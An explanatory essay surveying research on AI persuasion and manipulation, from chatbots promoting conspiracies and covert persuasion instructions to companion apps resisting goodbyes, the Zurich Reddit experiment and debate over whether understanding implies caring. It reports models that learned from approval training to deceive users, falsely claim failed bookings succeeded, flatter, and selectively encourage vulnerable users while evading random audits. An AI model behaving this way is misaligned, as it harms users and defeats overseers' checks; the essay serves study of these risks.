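Both studies involved choices that a person might reasonably be talked into, such as buying a riskier fund. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could also persuade people of claims that are almost certainly false. In 2024, Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had reported that talking to an AI could reduce belief in conspiracy theories, with effects that lasted for weeks. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) studied conspiracy theories that were still developing.

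The newer work on promoting conspiracies consists of four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the idea that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers assigned an AI at random to argue for or against the theory, and participants rated their belief again after the conversation. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false.

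The first three experiments used different versions of GPT-4o:

| | Change when AI argued for the theory | Change when AI argued against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Standard version | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 22.8% |
| Told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 points | −11.0 points | 5.9% |

On average, GPT-4o was about as good at spreading the theories as at debunking them, and its standard safeguards made no clear difference. But debunking may have been more likely to change people's minds a lot. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against a theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

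Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate cut the harmful effect by about two thirds and left debunking almost as strong as before. The harmful effect shrank partly because GPT-4o failed to argue for the theory in 15% of conversations, and often ended up arguing against it once it began listing accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. Even when GPT-4o did argue for the theory, its effect was only 64% of the standard version's.

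Fact-checks may not catch a misleading model, because it can mislead with true facts, as Ruth's adviser could by quoting only the fund's good years. The standard version still raised belief by 11.5 points in the quarter of conversations where its claims were most accurate.

In the fourth experiment, the researchers allowed four newer models to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. These three models complied with the request to promote the theories at least 88% of the time. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the theories, and lowered belief by 14.0 points, which shows that a capable model can refuse such a request. A higher share of false claims didn't obviously make a model more persuasive. About 41% of Claude's claims were false, compared with 89% of Gemini's, but Claude raised belief more.

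This experiment also tested whether new beliefs would spread. Participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. Debunking cut the proportion who would post in favour of a theory by 23.9 percentage points. Promoting a theory raised it by less than nine points with every model, and the rises could be due to chance. People may have half-believed a theory without wanting to endorse it in public. Participants never posted anything, so this is evidence only about their intentions.

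After the AI had argued for a theory, participants had a second conversation in which it corrected each false claim it had made. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points and left people 5.8 points more sceptical than when they started. The correction came straight away and targeted the specific claims that were false. Someone who picks up a false belief from a chatbot at home is unlikely to get such a correction, and this work doesn't show how well one would work after they had held the belief for months.

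### When training rewards approval

In all these experiments, researchers gave the model its goal. A model can also learn to manipulate people without anyone telling it to, if its developer trains it to win users' approval.

Suppose Ruth's bank trains its adviser on customer ratings. The adviser writes many replies, which vary a little in tone and content. Customers rate each one thumbs up or thumbs down, based on what they can see and how they feel at the time. Training then makes the adviser more likely to write replies like the ones people approved of, and the bank repeats the process with the new version. If false reassurance gets more approval than bad news, the adviser will offer a little more of it after each round. Nothing in the process checks whether customers are better off a year later, and the adviser's behaviour can drift without it intending anything.

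Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama 3 8B, a small model with ordinary safety training, on feedback from simulated users. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model had to book a trip with software that always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that it had made the booking or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another, users asked a chatbot therapist about urges such as taking drugs, and the chatbot learned to encourage the users who would reward it for doing so.

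It learned to do this even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in that way. A calculation with invented numbers shows why such a small minority is enough. Suppose that out of 100 users, 98 usually approve of honest advice and two usually prefer encouragement:

| Strategy | Approval from 98 ordinary users | Approval from 2 vulnerable users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 88.2 (90%) | 0.4 (20%) | 88.6 |
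| Encourages everyone | 29.4 (30%) | 1.8 (90%) | 31.2 |
| Encourages only the vulnerable | 88.2 (90%) | 1.8 (90%) | 90.0 |

The third strategy gets the most approval, so training favours it as long as something in the conversation reveals which users are vulnerable, as details of the user's background did in the simulations. The strategy is also hard to detect, because a tester who samples conversations at random will find 98% of them fine. Williams and colleagues found that their manipulative models often did no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding safety training or filtering out bad conversations helped in some settings, but in others it produced subtler manipulation.

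Another language model simulated the users, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that one of their four settings was unrealistic. The experiment showed that a model rewarded for user approval can learn targeted manipulation, but it did not show whether real users reward such manipulation.

A real case followed within months, when OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the main reward that had limited flattery. Several other changes may have contributed, so the case isn't a clean test of the theory. Before the release, a few expert testers thought the model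 felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because it did well in automated tests and the users who tried it liked it.

El and Zou (2025) found in *Moloch's Bargain* that the problem extends beyond flattery. They trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The models gained sales, votes and attention but also became more deceptive, even when instructed to stay truthful. The audiences were again artificial, so the gains may not carry over to people.

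The best evidence about real users comes from *Who's in Charge?*, in which Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They looked for exchanges that might distort a user's view of reality, or in which the user handed over decisions that depended on their own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting someone's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In some of these, Claude confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them. In other conversations, Claude wrote romantic messages that people seem to have sent word for word. Some later regretted it, including one who wrote "it wasn't me".

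Sharma and colleagues found that, among conversations users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got more thumbs up than average. So real people sometimes reward the behaviour that Williams and colleagues simulated. That doesn't mean approval caused it in Claude, and many of the users had asked for the agreement or scripts they got. A person may also have good reasons to let someone else decide. But a developer who trained a model on those ratings alone would encourage the riskier behaviour.

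### Companion chatbots and the moment of goodbye

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner, and many earn more when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how six popular apps responded when a user tried to leave. GPT-4o played the user in 200 conversations on each app, chatting briefly and then saying goodbye.

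Five of the apps replied with emotional pressure, in 37.4% of cases on average: 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. These replies included pleas, complaints that the user was leaving too soon, and hints at a secret or a selfie. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, never used emotional pressure.

The users hadn't asked for this behavior, though the companies may have. An outsider can't tell whether a company told its chatbot to discourage people from leaving, trained it on how long they stayed, or let it learn this from the romantic fiction and role-play that such characters imitate. Flourish's record suggests that a companion chatbot doesn't have to behave this way.

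De Freitas and colleagues built their own companion chatbot to measure the effect on people. After 15 minutes of chat, 1,161 participants said goodbye and received a randomly chosen reply. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Average messages sent afterwards | Average time stayed |
|---|---|---|
| A polite goodbye | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds |
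| Role-plays grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 seconds |

The hint kept people talking by making them curious, while the other tactics seem to have worked partly by making people angry enough to answer back. People didn't stay for enjoyment. In a sample of people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three quarters repeated that they wanted to go. Many were polite about it, and one offered to talk again after eight that evening.

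The experiment exaggerates the hint's power a little. "I want to say one more thing", unlike a polite goodbye, invites a reply in any conversation. The researchers had also told participants when to say goodbye, so they may have had no other reason to leave. An extra minute and a half is not much time, though it could add up for a lonely person who says goodnight to a chatbot every evening. In a further experiment, the hint worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation, so it doesn't seem to depend on a relationship. Making people feel guilty might depend on one, and a single chat with a stranger is a weak test of that tactic.

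De Freitas and colleagues then asked 1,137 other people what they thought of the same replies. On a 100-point scale, their intention to stop using such an app averaged 74 after the arm-grabbing and 70 after the pleading, compared with 46 after a neutral goodbye and 43 after the hint that the chatbot had a secret to tell. They rated the hint as more manipulative than the neutral goodbye but didn't mind it much. That gives a company a reason to drop the arm-grabbing and pleading and keep the hint, which was also more effective.

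### What people notice

People usually don't notice when a model manipulates them subtly. In the financial decisions in Sabour's study, 87% of participants who used an AI with a hidden goal called it helpful, compared with 97.5% of those who used a neutral one. About 13% mentioned an ulterior motive without being asked, and 29% did so when the AI also had a list of tactics. The tactics made the AI easier to spot but no more effective. For emotional decisions, fewer than 10% mentioned a motive, with or without the tactics. Asking participants directly would probably have revealed more suspicion, but it might also have created some.

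In the DeepMind study, people rated Gemini above the midpoint of the scale for giving a "balanced and objective perspective" on policy and finance, even though it was instructed to push one side. In the first two of Costello's experiments, people thought the AI that promoted a conspiracy theory was no more biased than the one that debunked it, and they rated its arguments as stronger. It was agreeing with something they already half believed, which may have made it more appealing. These results fit the finding that listeners could barely tell which debaters were making inaccurate claims.

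However, chatbots are less persuasive when they hide their intent. When Salvi and colleagues told their bookselling chatbots to be subtle, the share of readers who chose a sponsored title fell from 61.2% to 40.7%. That was still nearly double the rate with the search page, and only 14.6% of readers noticed any bias. A seller can therefore accept a weaker effect so that fewer customers notice the persuasion.

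Some people notice on their own that a chatbot is flattering them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes online discussions in which ChatGPT users complain about its flattery, and many blame a business decision to keep people engaged. One user concluded that loneliness had made the flattery easier to accept. People who never noticed the flattery wouldn't have joined these discussions, so the discussions can't be used to estimate how many users notice it.

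It helps to know what the chatbot is trying to do. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. Some saw no label, some saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated, and some saw that label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its purpose.

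| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's side |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The label made no difference because at least 98% of participants in every group, including the one without a label, knew they had been talking to an AI. Those who saw the instructions argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative, although the chatbot was the same in every group.

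A warning had much less effect in the book experiment. Salvi and colleagues told some readers that the chatbot would promote certain titles and marked those titles as sponsored, but 55.5% still chose one, a drop small enough to be due to chance. This may be because a sponsored book can still be a good read, so readers who know about the sponsorship have no strong reason to refuse it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's warning also revealed that the chatbot had been told to conceal its goal, which may have put people off more than the goal itself. Even after this warning, half of the chatbot's effect remained. Some of that may have been fair persuasion, since the chatbot was told to argue with facts and evidence, and people can still learn from a speaker they know is biased.

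## Does AI persuasion change minds outside experiments?

People in experiments discuss a subject the researchers have chosen, but at home they choose their own, and few ask to have their opinions challenged. A company that wanted to sway its users would have to work its message into conversations about other things. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, blatantly began putting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies about baseball and sinus treatments. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested the effect of a more careful attempt.

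### A chatbot with a hidden opinion

Velez and colleagues built their own AI assistant, with web search and voice features like commercial products have, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Participants spent four weeks getting used to it. In August 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. Over the next eight weeks, they paid everyone in the groups $4 for each week with at least ten conversations.

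For 1,422 people, the assistant had a secret instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. Another 1,106 used the assistant without the instruction. The remaining 632 also used the assistant without the instruction, but in the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The researchers covertly instructed the assistant to wait until a conversation touched on something like jobs, taxes or automation, and then to add one or two sentences for or against basic income. If someone asked how to budget after losing a job, for example, the assistant might give the advice and then mention that a basic income would make losing a job easier to cope with. It could do this at most once per conversation, and not at all if there was no natural opening. The researchers picked basic income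 because few Americans have firm views on it and it connects with many everyday topics, both of which should have made persuasion easier.

| | Covert chatbot over eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Movement on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in share taking the chatbot's side | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

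The last row scores answers to a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month as yes or no, with neutral answers counted as no. The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero. On the yes-or-no measure, its plausible range is from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7. Seven weekly surveys during the experiment detected no effect and no sign that one was building.

### Why the covert chatbot did so little

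The covert assistant had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the covert group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then gave all three groups a daily economics story and suggested questions about money, which gave it more chances, but 40% of the covert group still never saw basic income mentioned.

That explains only part of the gap. Among people who completed the final survey, the covert instruction raised the share who had heard at least one argument for the intended side by 51 percentage points. If it affected only those people, its effect on them was:

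effect on people reached = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This is twice the overall figure but still only a fifth of the effect of an open conversation.

Timing probably explains some of the rest. The open conversation took place minutes before people gave their final answers, while someone in the covert group might have last seen basic income mentioned weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening within a day of the survey, the effect on those reached was 0.14 standard deviations, twice as large again. These people weren't a random sample and may talk about money more than most, so this is only a rough guide to how much the effect had faded.

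The remaining difference, between 0.14 and 0.36, is consistent with the covert message being weaker. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one. If AI persuades mainly by supplying many facts, as the contests with human experts suggest, a passing remark leaves little room for them.

The choice of AI models doesn't explain the small effect. In a separate test, the two models behind the assistant, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, changed people's views of basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations in a single conversation. In a pilot study, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which had a similar hidden instruction to speak well of it. This moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later. A hidden instruction can have a noticeable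 effect when people discuss the subject it covers.

Velez and colleagues doubt that more exposure would have helped much. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for those with the fewest, and were no more persuaded. But that is a difference of only about one conversation, and the uncertainty in the comparison is larger than the whole covert effect, so the experiment could easily have missed a benefit from repetition.

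### What a more determined company could do

Velez and colleagues also argue that covert persuasion would drive away a company's customers. The covert group was more likely than the control group to say that the assistant felt biased and was trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. However, these differences were only 0.12 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale, and the covert group trusted and used the assistant about as much as the control group did. Researchers can detect a slight bias by comparing hundreds of users, but a single user has nothing to compare the replies with. Independent auditors who regularly ask a chatbot the same questions would be much more likely to notice a change in its politics.

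The experiment tested a restrained instruction on one issue, but a company could also train its model to be persuasive, feed it slanted sources or let it raise a subject more often. Twelve weeks is a short time to build trust. People who already trusted the assistant showed a larger covert effect than those who didn't (0.060 standard deviations compared with 0.021), although the difference could be due to chance. Participants also knew they were in a study that might expose them to persuasive material, which could have made them more guarded than ordinary customers.

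The experiment doesn't show how long either effect lasted, because the researchers cancelled a second survey after finding that the covert effect was so small. Most of the effect of the AI that beat human experts faded within ten months, so the gap between 21 points and 1 point might have narrowed considerably by the following summer.

The results apply best to subjects that users rarely raise. Only 0.04% of conversations on the platform concerned abortion and 0.3% immigration. In one week of September 2026, elections and voting accounted for about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude. A chatbot that promotes a political view must wait for a user to raise the subject or bring it up itself. A bank's adviser doesn't have to do either, because Ruth comes to it to ask about her savings. Customers likewise came to Salvi's bookselling chatbots to choose a book, and the chatbots nearly tripled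 the share who picked a sponsored title.

### Voters in three elections

Changing people's minds about candidates should be harder than changing their minds about basic income, since most voters have already taken a side. Hause Lin and colleagues tested AI persuasion before three national elections and published the results in *Nature* in December 2025. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, describes the American experiment, which ran two months before the 2024 presidential election. More than 2,300 people rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump on a 100-point scale before and after a short text conversation with a chatbot that supported one of the candidates.

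A pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, about four times the effect of advertisements that researchers had tested in 2016 and 2020. A pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. Before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved people about 10 points towards a candidate they had opposed.

In the American experiment, these shifts seldom changed how people planned to vote, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that about a third of the effect remained after a month. The larger shifts in Canada and Poland suggest that AI could matter more where fewer voters have made up their minds. So does the team's Massachusetts experiment, in which about 500 people discussed a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. Their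 opinions shifted more than anyone else's, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*.

The study also strengthens the case that much of the chatbots' persuasive effect comes from factual claims. The chatbots became far less persuasive when Lin's team stopped them from using facts. This is better evidence than the correlations in Hackenburg's experiments, because Lin's team directly changed whether the chatbots could use facts. Most of the claims were accurate, but chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

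These experiments come closer to a real election than the others because the candidates were real and people would soon be voting. But participants had agreed to the conversation, and Vargiu and Nai point out that many messages compete for attention in a real campaign. On the other hand, participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). That may have reduced the effect, since a chatbot in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment was half as persuasive when people could read its instructions.

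### The secret experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. They did not ask anyone's permission, so the study was not limited to willing participants. People on the forum post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes their view, even partly, they award its writer a "delta".

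*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's anonymous draft, explains how the system worked. For each post, it wrote 16 possible replies, and a language model picked one through a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winning reply for harmful content, and the system posted it after a delay, usually about 15 minutes. For a third of the posts, chosen at random, the system also guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. For another third, it used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas.

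| Source of the comment | Comments that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI with a guessed profile of the poster | 18% |
| AI that saw only the post | 17% |
| AI trained on successful comments | 9% |
| Human users | 3% |

The profile added almost nothing, as in other experiments on personalisation. Even without it, the AI did better than 96% of the forum's most successful regular contributors. Nobody on the forum said they suspected that the comments came from an AI.

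The comparison with the average human comment overstates the AI's advantage, because many people on Reddit write a quick reply and move on, while the AI submitted the best of 16 drafts. The comparison with successful contributors is fairer. The team also analysed only 478 of the 1,061 posts it had commented on, because the rest were later deleted. If posts were more likely to be deleted when the discussion had gone badly, the success rates would be too high. A delta is a public courtesy as well as a report of a changed mind, and nobody followed up to see whether the change lasted.

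The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. The AI accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". She objected that the researchers had deceived and manipulated people who had never consented. Another researcher, Sara Gilbert, feared that members would stop trusting that they were arguing with people, and that the forum would no longer serve its purpose as a result.

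The Zurich team apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but said the subject's importance justified it. They argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that people on the forum had asked for opposing arguments. But someone who asks strangers for arguments hasn't agreed to hear invented testimony about rape. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, though it judged the risks minimal and declined to block publication. The researchers later decided not to publish, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The ethics committee said it would consult online communities before approving such experiments.

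The deception also makes the results harder to interpret. People give extra weight to an argument from someone who has lived through the experience being discussed, so the system may have earned some of its deltas through a false identity. Linch thinks this makes the experiment more realistic, because people who use AI for harmful persuasion will lie too. In an earlier OpenAI test, paid raters placed GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human writers on the same forum, well below the Zurich system's result. But the Zurich system used several models, 16 drafts and a tournament to produce each comment, so lying can't explain all of the difference.

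### Getting people to listen

Tadepalli argues that if AI were as persuasive in the world as it is in experiments, the American midterm elections of November 2026 should have shown it. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side. A late swing towards the Republicans would have led polls to overestimate the Democrats, but polls underestimated them by about four points in key races.

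This is weak evidence. Many things besides advertising can make polls wrong, and they could easily hide an effect of a point or two. Using AI to make an advertisement is also very different from having it hold a conversation, which is how it did so well in experiments.

Tadepalli's figures on text messages are more telling. Some campaigns had AI chatbots text voters and discuss the election with them. One campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied. Suppose, generously, that every one of those conversations worked as well as the open conversation about basic income:

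0.017 × 21 ≈ 0.36 percentage points

The campaign would gain about 36 supporters for every 10,000 voters it texted. That might decide a very close race, but it is a tiny fraction of the effect on people who have a full conversation.

Low response rates also limit how much money AI can save. AI conversations cost very little, but campaigns still have to pay to reach people. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) accounts for both whether voters receive a message and whether they accept it. According to Simon, it estimates that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving would be useful to a campaign but wouldn't transform politics.

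Linch rates AI's persuasive ability in the wider world well below its experimental results because of the lack of visible effects. Other researchers put more weight on the experiments. Anna Gausen of the AI Security Institute argues in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* that experiments with nearly 100,000 people show that AI influence "isn't a future risk". Hackenburg and colleagues, quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026), treat AI's advantage over human persuaders as established and ask how, where and for whom people will use it.

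There are also reasons to expect little visible effect so far, even if the ability is real. Campaigns were still experimenting with AI text conversations in 2026. Ace Parsi, an early user and a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI" (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, 2026). Skilled covert influence would also be hard to detect. Nobody on r/ChangeMyView spotted the Zurich accounts in four months, and the public learned of them only because of the disclosure.

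The second argument needs limits, because it could explain away any failure to find an effect. Velez and colleagues knew who had received the secret instruction and measured those people's opinions directly, so they didn't need anyone to notice the covert messages. They still found very little effect. Their experiment is evidence against one method, the brief aside in an unrelated conversation, but it didn't test others.

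One of the untested methods is to influence what a chatbot tells people who ask it about politics. Millions of Americans now look to AI for election information, and chatbots sometimes recommend candidates (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). Campaigns have noticed, and Jordan Haines of Run for Something, a group that supports liberal candidates, told Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots say about them. He leads a team that built a system for campaigns to use, so he has an interest in saying this. But a campaign that did influence a chatbot's answers would reach voters just when they wanted information, through a source with no obvious stake in the election.

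### Propaganda, recruitment and fraud

Governments and criminals already use AI to influence people. The AI Security Institute lists reports of state-linked groups using it to build false identities and get hired as IT workers by Western companies, extremist groups using it to recruit on a larger scale, and propagandists using it to produce material quickly in many languages. The Institute adds that such examples don't show how effective the influence is.

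The available evidence suggests that AI propaganda has small effects. OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations, from 2024, described five campaigns that had used its models. Tadepalli notes that none of them scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. Some operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. By 2026, Iranian state propagandists were using Claude to draft the doctrine behind their campaigns, according to *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026), but whether such campaigns change public opinion remained an open question. The record is biased towards failed campaigns because companies can report only the operations they catch, and clumsy ones are easier to catch.

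Average effects are a poor guide to the danger from fraud and recruitment. A political campaign needs to move many people, but a fraudster can profit from a handful. If a fraudster's AI texted 100,000 people, got the same 1.7% response rate as the campaign, and persuaded one in a hundred of those who replied to send money, there would be 17 victims. Only the response rate in this example is a real figure. A survey of the 100,000 would show almost no effect. An AI could easily hold all 1,700 conversations at once, so cheap labour may add more to the danger than extra persuasive skill. An AI agent may need only one person to agree, as when a model in an AI Security Institute test tried to persuade the maintainer of a software project to accept malicious code.

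## Does understanding what people want make an AI care about it?

An AI that talks a pensioner out of her savings and one that helps her protect them may know exactly the same things about her. They differ in what they use that knowledge for. It is easy to describe a simple system that understands people this well and remains indifferent to them, though some philosophers and AI researchers doubt that a very intelligent one could.

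### Two systems with the same knowledge

Suppose Ruth's bank sells a health insurance policy with a serious defect: it doesn't cover illnesses the buyer already has. Two AI systems share one accurate model of the bank's customers, and each has to choose among three sales messages. One is honest about the defect, one leaves it out, and one creates false urgency by claiming that the offer ends tonight. The shared model predicts how many customers will buy and how much better or worse off each buyer will be. With invented numbers:

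| Message | Customers who buy | Effect on each buyer's welfare | Average effect per customer contacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 30% | +2 | 0.3 × 2 = +0.6 |
| Omits the defect | 50% | −1 | 0.5 × −1 = −0.5 |
| False urgency | 60% | −3 | 0.6 × −3 = −1.8 |

People who buy after the honest message gain because they are mostly the healthy customers whom the policy suits.

A system that maximises sales will choose false urgency, while one that maximises the customers' welfare will choose the honest message. For every 100 customers, the first sells 60 policies and leaves people 180 points worse off in total, while the second sells 30 and leaves them 60 points better off. Both systems understand the customers, and the sales system correctly predicts the harm to each buyer, but it doesn't use that prediction when it chooses a message.

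A system that cares only about sales can still have a reason to be honest. Suppose 60% of misled buyers cancel once they discover the defect. The two misleading messages then produce 20 and 24 lasting sales per 100 customers, compared with 30 for the honest one, so the sales system switches to the honest message. But it would still mislead any customer it expected not to cancel, and a better understanding of people would help it identify more of those customers.

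Nor does caring a little guarantee good treatment. Suppose a third system values both sales and welfare, and counts one point of welfare as worth w sales:

score = share who buy × (1 + w × effect on buyer)

When w is 0.1, the honest message scores 0.36, false urgency 0.42 and omitting the defect 0.45. This system cares enough about customers to give up the most harmful message, but it still deceives them by omitting the defect. It becomes honest only when w is above 2/11, or about 0.18.

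The example shows that knowledge and goals can be separate in a simple program. Someone who thinks understanding leads to care will reply that a really intelligent system wouldn't be built like that, or couldn't stay that way.

### The charge of incoherence

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher then at Wells College, made the best-known argument of this kind. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore 2014) attacks stories in which an AI told to make humans happy forces everyone onto a drip of pleasure chemicals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, had told a similar story. In it, an AI trained to value smiling faces fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had already asked how an AI could be clever enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley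 face from a human face.

Loosemore argues that a superintelligence would know its reasoning can go wrong, because its abstract concepts are vague, its probabilities contain errors and it has to cut long searches short. When the people who asked for happiness protest that they didn't mean the drip, the AI has excellent evidence that it has made a mistake. The disaster happens only if it still treats its conclusion as beyond question. Loosemore calls this assumption the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility" and argues that no coherent system could combine it with the knowledge that it makes mistakes. If a machine could tolerate such a glaring contradiction, we would expect it to blunder in other areas too, including any attempt to outwit the people trying to switch it off.

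The argument assumes only that an AI would be consistent, not that it would share human morals. Loosemore also thinks the stories depend on an outdated picture of AI, in which a machine reasons by strict logic from a single written goal. He expects intelligent machines to work more like brains, balancing a large number of weak constraints, so that no single badly worded goal could override everything else.

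Rob Bensinger of MIRI had replied in 2013 to an earlier article by Loosemore. He argued that an AI may understand perfectly well what its makers meant and still not act on it, because its goals refer to something else. He summed this up as a genie that knows but doesn't care. Bensinger also argued that programmers have to set an AI's goals before it is intelligent enough to help them, so it won't correct their mistakes later, however intelligent it becomes, unless they have already made it want to.

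Loosemore complained that Bensinger had refuted a claim he never made, that an AI too stupid to understand "be friendly" would be too stupid to be dangerous. He was accepting the stories' premise that the AI sincerely tries to make people happy. If checking with people is part of that goal, an AI that carried on with the dopamine drip would be acting against its own goal as well as its makers' wishes.

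This complaint is fair, and it shows that the two men disagree because they are describing AIs with different goals. A reply in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, an online discussion of Loosemore's paper, points out that an AI can be humble about all its beliefs without doubting its goal, since a goal isn't a belief that could turn out to be false. If the programmers told it to make people's brain chemistry match a sample taken from happy people, their later protests are no evidence that the chemistry doesn't match.

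The sales system is coherent in this way. It could agree with every customer complaint and still send the same message the next day. But a system that really aimed to help customers would be making a mistake if it used false urgency, and Loosemore gives a good reason to expect a competent system to detect that mistake. His argument therefore gives us reason to think that an AI with the right goal is less likely to misinterpret it disastrously, but it doesn't show that developers will manage to give an AI that goal.

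Whether an AI that understands what people want will also care about it depends largely on its goal. Yudkowsky worried that an AI told to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains to make them satisfied. Loosemore asks why the AI wouldn't check with them first, as its instructions require. This is a good objection if the AI's goal is to ask people and respect what they say. If its goal is to get people to say yes, changing them is one way to succeed, and chatbots trained on users' approval have already learned milder ways of doing that.

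Loosemore's prediction about design has held up well, since language models are huge networks of interacting parts and don't reason from a single written goal. But that kind of design doesn't ensure kindness. His own example of intelligence that works this way is humans, some of whom deceive others for their own gain.

### Can reason alone make someone care?

This dispute stems from a much older one about whether reason can create desires. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume distinguished beliefs, which are supposed to fit the world, from desires, which lead us to change it. "Reason is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions," he wrote. He meant that reason can tell us how to get what we want but can't make us want it. Oxford University Press's *What might superintelligences value?* observes that popular debate about superintelligence mostly follows Hume.

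Hume thought that facts can change some desires. A reader's comment on the same essay gives the example of someone who wants to drink a glass of gin until she learns that it contains petrol. Her desire changes only because she wanted a pleasant drink, and she still wants one. In the same way, the sales system stops using false urgency when it learns that buyers will cancel, but it keeps pursuing sales.

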